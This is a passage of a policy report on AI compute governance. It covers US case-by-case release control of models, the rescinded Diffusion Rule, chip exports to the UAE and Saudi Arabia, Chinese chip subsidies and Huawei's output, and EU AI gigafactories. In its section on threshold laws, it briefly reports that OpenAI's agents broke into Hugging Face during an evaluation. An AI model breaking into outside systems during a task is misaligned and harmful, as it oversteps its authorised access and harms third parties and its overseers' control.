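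Commerce's best reply is probably that access to a model gradually gives away what it has learned, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of the first model's answers, a method called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that this is probably not enough, because the rules do not treat the possibility of laborious copying as a release. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

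The Trump administration had earlier given up a firmer basis for controlling models when BIS rescinded Biden's AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. The rule would have put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the export-control list, using a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have known in advance which models the government considered sensitive, though the rule would not have settled whether answering a question is an export.

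On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this should not become the "long-term default". The government approved a wider release in July. On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) criticized the arrangement as licensing in all but name, and on the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) did the same.

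Officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Information reported in November that they were still refusing to release details.

### Can case-by-case control replace thresholds?

The June letter took a model out of use within days, which no threshold law in the United States can do. It was also based on what the model could do, and officials could not have learned from a compute threshold that Mythos was good at hacking. Keeping the benchmark secret is also defensible, since developers could train their models to score just below a published one.

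But this kind of control depends on the government knowing about a model, and in June it knew because Anthropic had announced what Mythos could do. A developer that saw Anthropic lose its two best models for 18 days has a reason to say less about its next one. SB 53 requires every developer above the threshold to publish a report, whether or not the results are alarming.

Timing is another weakness. A company knows before training starts whether a run will pass 10^26 FLOP, but it learns the model's abilities only during and after training. Reviews before release also come too late for models that cause harm while their developers are still testing them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. The threshold laws do a little better, because California requires companies to report on internal use. The BIS rule would have done better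 still, because it would have required them to report their plans.

Commerce's method also works only for models that stay on the developer's own servers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that the export rules exempt widely distributed software, which could include models with published weights.

Unwritten rules also allow favouritism. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, worries that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's for personal reasons. The government's financial interest in chip sales could also influence which AI companies officials allow to grow. A published threshold would not remove that interest, but it would let anyone check whether officials had applied the same rule to every company.

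The administration has also prepared poorly for the job it has taken on. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, said the current one had hired no experts for this work and had ended up with an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. The Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has changed its name twice. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that the Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, will ask whether the centre still has enough staff and independence.

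Case-by-case control is therefore a poor substitute for thresholds, though it could be a useful second step. A compute threshold can identify the few companies whose models should be tested, and the tests can show which models need restrictions. *Tech Policy Press* recommends this combination, along with incident reporting and checks on models that change after release.

A bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives would bring some of this into federal law. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would stop states from making or enforcing laws on the development of AI models for three years. This could be a good trade if the federal duties were at least as strong as those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If they were weaker, states could not fill the gap with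 their own laws on model development until the ban ended. By then, the largest training runs would be 125 times as large if they grew fivefold a year.

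## American chips for data centres in the Gulf

The reporting laws in Europe and California apply to a developer wherever it puts its chips, but they do not let American officials enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi or limit how many chips are there. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to set such limits for most of the world. The Trump administration dropped them four months later and made deals with individual governments. The largest are with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which have cheap energy and plenty of capital but depend on the United States for advanced chips.

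### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in Biden's last full week in office. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes its three tiers of countries. Close allies could buy AI chips without a licence, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. All other countries, including the Gulf states, got an allocation of computing power. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that officials would normally approve licences until a country's imports, not counting small orders, reached its allocation, and refuse them after that.

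A company could avoid the national allocation if BIS approved it in advance as a "validated end user". American and allied companies could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half in the United States. An American cloud company with a million controlled chips could therefore have put at most 70,000 in the UAE. Companies from other countries could apply for national status, which had a separate limit for each host country.

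Validated companies also had to meet security requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists checks on owners, staff and supply chains, AI-specific cybersecurity, and compliance with FedRAMP High, the standard for cloud services that hold the American government's most sensitive unclassified data. BIS called such requirements "safety and security mitigations", but those it listed addressed theft and diversion, and none required model testing.

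The framework was also meant to promote exports. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Biden's officials wanted other countries to use American chips, but they wanted the largest training sites to stay in the United States and allied countries.

### Withdrawal and the current rule

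Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework, which it said would have stifled innovation and downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised a replacement in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), and Jeffrey Kessler told his enforcement staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. A GAO decision about this non-enforcement policy added to the confusion over which rules applied, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), although GAO could not make BIS enforce anything.

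By March 2026 officials had drafted a replacement that set requirements by the size of an export instead of by country. Exports of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's latest chips would have needed only a fairly simple review. Alper and Nellis of Reuters reported that a foreign company wanting up to 100,000 would have needed assurances from its government, and that a site with up to 200,000 might have had to admit American export officials. Above 200,000 chips for one company in one country, the host government would have had to make strict security commitments and match the project with investment in American AI, according to Capital Brief's *US drafts rules requiring American approval for all AI chip exports worldwide*. Saif Khan, the former Biden adviser, thought the draft could help against diversion but that its licence requirements were too broad. Commerce withdrew the draft that month, according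 to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Framework. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to countries that BIS lists as security, missile-technology or arms-embargo concerns, including Saudi Arabia, and to the five countries with a high risk of diversion, such as Malaysia and Singapore. Exports to Chinese-owned companies need a licence wherever the companies are. Exports to most of Europe do not need one, and no country has a cap on how many chips it may hold.

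### The Abu Dhabi campus and the Saudi projects

On 15 May 2025, the day the framework's requirements would have taken effect, Trump and the Emirati president unveiled a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives its planned size as five gigawatts, starting with one. The one-gigawatt cluster is called Stargate UAE. G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, leads the consortium of American partners that will build the campus.

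*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a paper for the think tank CNAS, reports that the deal would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Under the 7 per cent limit, a single American company would have needed more than 7 million chips to put that many in one such country. Saudi Arabia's agreements were mostly between companies and included over $80 billion of investment in both directions. Its national AI company, Humain, spoke of 600,000 chips over three years.

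The licences came slowly and covered far fewer chips. In November 2025 Commerce authorised the export of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each to G42 and Humain, enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). At 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, 500,000 chips a year would need about 1.4 gigawatts of new capacity every year, and the finished campus could hold about 1.75 million.

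Even one such data centre is large enough to matter for AI safety. At 30 per cent of their peak speed, 35,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in under four months, and Blackwell chips are considerably faster.

Commerce attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to these sales. It reportedly approved them only after pressing the UAE to honour its promises to invest in the United States, so the department judging the risk of the exports was also using them to secure investment. Before the approvals, the UAE's national security adviser had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. This does not prove that the purchase influenced the licences, but it makes decisions that officials took in private harder to trust.

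Construction has continued through the war with Iran. According to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026), two buildings totalling 200 megawatts were complete by 8 December 2026. They have room for about 70,000 Blackwell chips.

### Licence-free chips for the UAE

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into the same favoured export category as long-standing NATO allies. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists who can now import AI chips there without a licence. They are Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces; G42 and its cloud company Core42; and eight American companies with their subsidiaries, among them Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Other buyers, including state-owned companies, still need a licence or must ask BIS to add them to the list. BIS expected the change to save $950 in paperwork by cutting about 50 licence applications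 a year, each of which would have given it a chance to set conditions.

Just Security wrote that the UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments in return. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) mentions only a renewed promise to invest, including "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, and gives no amount. BIS does keep an export control officer in the country and says it works closely with Emirati authorities to prevent diversion.

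The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. By then they are supposed to have become American companies; otherwise they must apply to stay on the list. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. This could partly make up for the chips being abroad, because an American court can order an American company to hand over records it keeps in another country. Inspectors would still need Emirati consent.

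### Chinese companies and rented chips

A Chinese company that can rent chips over the internet does not need to smuggle them, and location checks cannot detect such rentals. The Emirati campus could well attract such customers, since G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants to export AI services, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Just Security warned in August that the July rule had made the problem worse. The limits on Chinese remote use of Emirati data centres had been conditions of export licences, so they ended with the licences.

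The November rule was the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, according to Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026). It restored a limit by requiring exporters to get a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed, which is about 760 H100s. A company renting that many would need almost three years to repeat GPT-4's training.

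The rule also covers changes of use after delivery, so an operator that later takes on a large Chinese customer may need a licence. Data centres networked to work as one count as a single site. Those already over the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The limit also applies to G42 and the other approved buyers in the UAE, because the July rule left restrictions on end use in place.

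The rule's weak point is that it depends on the exporter knowing who will use the chips, which the data centre's operator knows much better than Nvidia does. A Chinese customer could rent through a shell company in another country, or rent a little from each of several unconnected operators. The rule also applies only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip abroad, so it does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Ohio.

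The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January 2026, would close that gap by extending export-control law from controlled chips to their use over a network. BIS could then regulate the rental directly, including of chips that left the United States years ago. The bill would also give the restriction a firmer legal basis. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier data centres "contestable", and companies could argue in court that they were told for years that cloud services were outside the export rules.

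### The American AI exports programme

The Gulf deals are part of a wider effort to sell American AI abroad. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed agencies to work with companies on "full-stack" export packages, which combine chips, cloud services and models. The Commerce Department runs the programme. An executive order from the same month directed federal lenders to support the packages with loans, guarantees and other finance. This is industrial policy in the ordinary sense, except that the factories and data centres it supports may be in any country.

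Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced more support in February 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies* lists new financing (including a World Bank fund), a National Champions Initiative, a U.S. Tech Corps, and NIST work on standards for AI agents. The standards have the clearest connection to safety, because a foreign buyer could insist on agents that meet them.

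American diplomats also promote hardware exports. In a trade deal that lowered American tariffs, Malaysian companies promised to buy about $150 billion of American chips, aerospace products and data-centre equipment over five years, according to Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*. The November rule then required Malaysian buyers to apply for licences. The two policies are compatible if honest buyers get licences quickly, but export promotion gives officials a reason to approve doubtful applications.

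Some of the public money could weaken oversight in other countries. The State Department offers grants to promote AI adoption abroad, and the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy's *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption* (2026) says the programme "opposes burdensome regulations that could hinder private sector innovation". A government's requirement to test powerful models might count as burdensome. The grants would then work against safety rules, as does the threat to withhold broadband money from American states.

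### Guarding chips and bringing money home

Some terms in these deals are meant to keep chips away from China, and others to bring money to the United States.

| Term | Aim | What is public | How anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the November 2025 licences | Stop diversion | A general description | Companies' reports to BIS |
| Saudi government's assurances | Stop diversion | That they exist | Through the two governments |
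| List of approved buyers in the UAE | Stop diversion | The full rule | Export records and site visits |
| Limit on compute for Chinese companies | Stop remote use | The full rule | Operators' customer records |
| G42 becoming an American company | Both | The deadline | Registration and share ownership |
| Matching investment in American AI | Money at home | The promise | Spending on new data centres |
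| Gulf purchases of American chips | Money at home | Targets | Chipmakers' accounts |

The terms against diversion are easier to read than the investment terms but harder to verify. Anyone can look up the limit for Chinese customers, but only the operator sees who is logged in. A new data centre in Texas is easy to see, but without a published amount nobody outside government can tell whether the UAE has kept its promise to invest. It is also hard to know whether Emirati investors would have paid for the data centre anyway, since Gulf funds were already looking for returns from AI abroad.

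Matching investment is the only financial term that could also help oversight because, unlike revenue from chip sales, it adds compute under American law. If the UAE paid for as much capacity in the United States as it built at home, American officials would have authority over half of the new chips.

None of the published terms concerns the safety of the models trained in the Gulf. They do not require buyers to evaluate models for dangerous abilities, report large training runs or hold back risky releases. American developers there would still have to report to California and Europe, but an Emirati developer that served only its own government might not have to report to anyone.

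### Should the Gulf have American chips?

Egan makes the most careful case for selling chips to the Gulf. She argues that the country that supplies the world's compute gets a say in how people use it, and that partners who cannot buy from the United States will look elsewhere. China is spending close to $100 billion through a state fund on its own chip industry. But Egan wants the largest training sites to stay in the United States and its closest allies, with safeguards to keep the Gulf states from overtaking the United States. The July rule contains no such limit for approved buyers, so her argument supports a stricter deal than the one Washington made.

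Administration officials also argue that China will sell to the Gulf if the United States does not. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* doubts that China can export enough chips to do so soon. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* sensibly concludes that the United States can demand clear conditions and other concessions as long as it is the only country able to supply high-end chips at scale. Chinese competition may become a real threat later, which is a reason to settle the terms now but a poor reason to have dropped the licences in 2026.

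Critics also worry about Chinese companies and chip smuggling in the UAE. According to Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud both operate there, and a source said that organised smugglers had moved AI chips from the UAE to China. An administration official said that the most powerful training site of 2029 could be in the UAE. If so, the United States would need Emirati cooperation to inspect the site where inspection matters most, and would have more to lose by pressing for that cooperation.

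CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* compares four of the Emirati and Saudi deals and finds that the amount of operational control Americans keep varies a good deal. The United States can hold an American company to account if it owns the chips and employs the administrators, but a local company that buys its own chips mostly answers to its own government. The July rule nonetheless gives G42 the same licence-free access to chips as Microsoft, at least until April.

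The war has added a risk that licence conditions cannot remove. Iranian drones and missiles struck data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and Just Security reported in August that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. Just Security calculates that a six-month delay, more expensive shipping and war insurance would probably make an Emirati data centre earn less than an American one. Investors may therefore keep more compute under American law than the export rules require.

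## China's subsidies for its own AI chips

The United States can set terms for the Gulf because no other country can yet supply as many AI chips. China has subsidised its own chip industry for more than a decade, partly to avoid depending on the United States in the same way. If it succeeds, much of the world's compute will come from companies that American export rules do not cover. That would be an example of the concentration effect, in which support for new producers weakens a chokepoint, and China is the best place to test it.

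### Capital, cheap power and a ban on foreign chips

The Chinese state funds chipmakers mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually known as the Big Fund, which buys shares in companies such as SMIC, China's largest foundry. Its backers put in about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or close to $100 billion in all. The fund helps companies build factories, but it does not make anyone buy the chips. Chinese AI developers long preferred Nvidia's chips, largely because they knew and trusted its software.

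Cheap electricity gives data-centre owners a reason to switch to Chinese chips. In September 2025 Beijing banned purchases of certain Nvidia chips, and technology companies complained that the Chinese replacements cost more to run. The Chinese chips use 30 to 50 per cent more power than Nvidia's H20, according to TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption*. Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia responded by cutting large data centres' electricity bills by up to half, but only for those that run on Chinese chips, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. With the full discount, a data centre that uses 50 per cent more electricity still pays a quarter less than before. The research firm Trivium China (2025) sees the policy as Beijing using its abundant power, one of its few advantages over the United States in AI infrastructure. The national energy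 plan for 2026 to 2030 is the first to take account of AI's demand for electricity, according to DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026).

In autumn 2025 regulators went further and required new data centres that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips, two people told Reuters (Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). Regulators ordered centres less than 30 per cent complete to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide on projects further along case by case. A private company in a north-western province that had planned to use Nvidia chips had to suspend its project before breaking ground.

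Like the CHIPS Act guardrails, this rule is a subsidy condition, but it governs the chips inside a data centre. It could apply to most of the market, because most of China's data centres have received state funding. Reuters counted more than $100 billion of such funding for Chinese AI data centres since 2021. Neither of Reuters' sources knew whether the rule applied nationwide, and the regulators did not comment.

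Beijing enforced the condition even though companies lost equipment they had already installed and the country gave up compute it badly needed. But the condition is easy to check, because an official can walk into a server hall and see whose chips are in the racks. A requirement that developers test their models would take far more expertise to enforce, so the Chinese rule is better evidence that governments can enforce conditions on hardware than that they can enforce safety conditions in general.

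### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and relies increasingly on SMIC to make them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million, each several times as fast as a Huawei chip. Huawei's output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

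The newest Ascend, the 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which came out four years earlier. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's next generation. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of the 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much compute per dollar but about the same memory speed.

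Memory limits Huawei's output more than processors do. Chinese companies have only begun to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They stockpiled more than 10 million foreign units before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI, which matched each kind of Ascend chip to a likely source of memory, expects that supply to run out in 2026.

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Likely memory |
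|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

On these figures, about a third of Huawei's chips still need foreign memory, and only one in six carries Chinese HBM.

Only 20 to 30 per cent of the HBM chips made by CXMT, China's largest memory maker, are usable, compared with around 70 per cent at SK Hynix, according to a Reuters report that Popa (2026) summarised in late October in *CXMT to start AI memory production*. CXMT planned to start making its latest type of HBM within two months. Four weeks later, Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not said who supplied its own-brand memory. If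 that memory came from a Korean company, through a smuggler or an old stockpile, Huawei's best chip still depends on the foreign supply that China's subsidies are meant to replace.

Epoch AI also estimated how much Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. The gap between the two companies is the product of two ratios:

compute gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per unit of HBM

In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each unit of it, which gives it nearly 200 times as much compute overall. By 2028 its memory lead should fall to 11 times as CXMT expands, but its lead in compute per unit of memory should rise to 9 times as its chips improve, so it would still have about 100 times as much compute. Public money can narrow the memory gap by paying for memory factories, but compute per unit of memory depends on manufacturing processes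 that need foreign machines.

Huawei cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand in China. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that it postponed the chips' global launch for this reason. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted the shortage while bringing forward the training version of its next chip by nine months. Eric Xu, who heads Huawei, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to *Глава Huawei* (ServerNews, 2026). He may well be right, since the US and Chinese governments have together ended most of Nvidia's legal sales there.

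### Horinger and DeepSeek

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its size for Epoch AI without any help from the operator. They identified the cooling units on each building from satellite images and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which indicated how much power the servers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips would have filled the buildings. Their estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

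A site with 7 per cent of Colossus 2's compute can still train powerful models. If Horinger's chips worked as one cluster at 30 per cent of their peak performance, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, in about seven weeks. Horinger is also close to the size at which Biden's revoked order would have required an American owner to report a cluster. Its 8-bit compute is above that reporting threshold, and its 16-bit compute is slightly below it.

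The Horinger site is weaker evidence of Chinese independence than its use of Huawei chips might suggest. Nearly all its chips are 910Cs, many of which reportedly contain processors made by TSMC. Analysts who took a 910C apart also found Korean memory. Horinger therefore shows how much compute China could assemble with parts from foreign suppliers that it was not supposed to have access to. The first large site built with the 950 will be a better test of Chinese manufacturing.

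DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to people quoted in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). These would supply about 80,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as much computing power as Horinger has now, and would use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

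DeepSeek earlier tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier than training one because it needs less coordination between thousands of chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

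### Did American controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

China wanted its own chips long before the United States restricted sales of AI chips in October 2022. It set up the Big Fund in 2014 and launched Made in China 2025 the next year, a plan to raise the domestic share of core components and materials to 70 per cent within ten years. American Affairs' *Reviving Economic Statecraft for National Security* puts the plan's financing and subsidies in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Some of the growth since 2022 would have happened without the controls.

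Yet seven years of that plan had done little to change which AI chips Chinese companies bought. Nvidia says it had 95 per cent of the Chinese market in 2022 and none by late 2025. The subsidies had paid for factories, and when export controls cut off Nvidia's best chips, companies that had not wanted Huawei's chips began buying them. It is hard to tell from the timing how much of this shift the controls caused. ChatGPT came out a month after them, and the demand it created would have helped any company with AI chips to sell. Beijing also pushed Nvidia out with its own bans. Nvidia's figure covers only legal sales in China, so it excludes chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad.

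Ordinary computer memory allows a rough comparison with AI chips, because Samsung and SK Hynix could keep selling it in China. Chinese memory makers still had a record year in 2026, which suggests that subsidies can build a competitor without a foreign embargo, although a worldwide memory shortage also boosted their results. A proper study would compare many kinds of chip that received similar Chinese support, some under American controls and some not, and measure whether China replaced imports of the controlled ones faster.

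The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that US export controls have disrupted the chip industry at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, and that Huawei's efforts to rebuild the supply chain show how hard it is to slow China down. The essay does not estimate how far Huawei would have got without the controls, so it shows that China responded to them but not how much of Huawei's progress is due to them.

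Banning the sale of Nvidia's chips to China sends customers to Huawei, while banning the sale of lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) keeps Huawei from making enough chips for them. As long as Huawei is selling everything it can make, extra customers cannot raise its output much. They can still help it improve its products, because developers who struggle with its Ascend chips find software faults that Huawei can then fix. Epoch AI expects this to help Huawei over time, but thinks its software is still years behind Nvidia's.

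The November 2026 rules may provide new evidence because they also tightened controls on foundries and packaging firms. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that Biren, a smaller chip designer, says it has already replaced the affected foreign parts and services with Chinese or in-house ones. Investors were less confident, and Biren's shares fell to their lowest since it listed.

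### Two readings of the same numbers

Supporters of the controls argue that China is still short of compute despite enormous subsidies. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Chinese companies rent 24 per cent of their AI compute from data centres abroad and get another 22 per cent from smuggled chips, according to the Korean news report *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026). The developer Z.AI was struggling to finish a model due in November. Its rival Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to over a year if it loses its overseas compute, because Chinese chips cannot make up the shortfall.

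*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, on which a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia makes this year. Epoch AI's projection for 2028 is a safer basis for the argument. If Huawei relies on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI expects it to make about a million H100-equivalents that year, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

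The opposing view is that controls and subsidies are together creating a supply of chips that Washington cannot monitor or cut off. This supply matters even if Huawei does not match Nvidia. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 exceeds Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A developer that could gather a year's production in one cluster and reach 30 per cent of the cluster's peak performance could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under five days. Under Epoch AI's most optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least half of Nvidia's 2026 output.

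Both readings can be true. Huawei's share is tiny, and that is the relevant figure for anyone who mainly wants an American lead. But a rule meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model depends on how much compute is outside its reach. That amount is already large, and better algorithms make the problem worse every year. So far, the concentration effect has barely reduced the American lead, but it has made it considerably less plausible that a worldwide system of oversight could rely on a few American companies.

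The chokepoints further up the supply chain are stronger. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce EUV machines like ASML's until after 2030. The LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after that, if China masters the technology while America runs short of power.

| Evidence to watch | Controls still bind | Independent supply is growing |
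|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2027, after the HBM stockpile runs out | Falls or stalls | Keeps rising |
| Memory inside the 950DT | Korean | Chinese |
| Share of CXMT's HBM chips that work | Stays near 20 to 30 per cent | Approaches SK Hynix's 70 per cent |
| Chinese models after remote access tightens in February 2027 | Release dates slip | Developers move their training to Ascend |
| Huawei's global launch | Still on hold | Goes ahead |

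The February deadline should be especially informative because it restricts a large part of China's compute on a known date while the subsidies continue. Chinese companies may find ways around the rule, so a steady flow of new models would not prove that the models were trained on Chinese chips. Details of the training hardware would be better evidence than release dates.

### Does Beijing use compute to oversee AI?

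Chips outside American control are still subject to Chinese law. The Chinese government could require the operator of any large cluster to report its training runs, and it could make reporting a condition of the state funding that most data centres have already accepted. Advocates of safety conditions want this kind of leverage, but the government has mostly used it to decide whose chips companies buy.

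The Chinese government collects information about data centres for other purposes. It has tracked their energy use since 2020, according to Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*. An energy regulator with these records could probably identify the largest AI sites, as Cottier and Bye did by looking at the sites' cooling equipment, but it would not learn what they were training. China's 2023 rules on generative AI make companies register public chatbots and assess their security if the services have the potential to influence public opinion, regardless of how much compute went into the model.

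A newer proposal comes closer to compute governance. Beijing wants clearer limits on exports of AI technology, covering leading models, advanced agents, chip design and large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). Officials would have to define a large cluster, as they would for a domestic reporting rule. But the proposal is meant to control which technology leaves the country, much like American export controls.

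Foreign governments know even less about Chinese compute. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. It maps more than 1,000 facilities and puts the total at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. Satellites can find a large site, but Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. An inspector inside the building could determine the number in a day, but would need the Chinese government's permission to enter.

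## Publicly funded computing in Europe, Britain and California

A government that funds computing time can decide who gets it, which a factory grant does not allow. The European Union and Britain both provide AI computing to researchers and companies, and California's AI safety law includes a plan for a public cluster. In principle, these governments can set terms each time they allocate computing time, whereas a government has little power over a grant recipient once it has paid.

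### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which the EU runs with its member states and partner countries, buys supercomputers for public use. Those with staff and software for AI developers are called AI factories. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents. It ranked among the world's ten fastest supercomputers in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), but the owners of most large private AI clusters do not enter the ranking. A second European machine of the same class is due in 2027.

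In January 2026 the EU changed its rules to let EuroHPC JU also support "AI gigafactories", which must be at least three times as large as JUPITER. EuroHPC JU invited bids in July, and its *Tender Specifications* (2026) provide for four medium sites, which must grow from 25,000 to at least 75,000 H100-equivalents, and three large ones, which must grow from 40,000 to at least 100,000.

Private consortia will build and run these machines, at an estimated cost of at least €4 billion to €5 billion each. The EU and its member states will not own them but will buy computing time for five years. The EU will pay €100 million for each medium site and €200 million for each large one, or €1 billion in all, and member states must at least match that. Another €4 billion from the EU depends on its budget for 2028 to 2034. The EU's payments may not exceed 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment.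 If member states match those payments exactly, public money would cover at most about a third of that cost.

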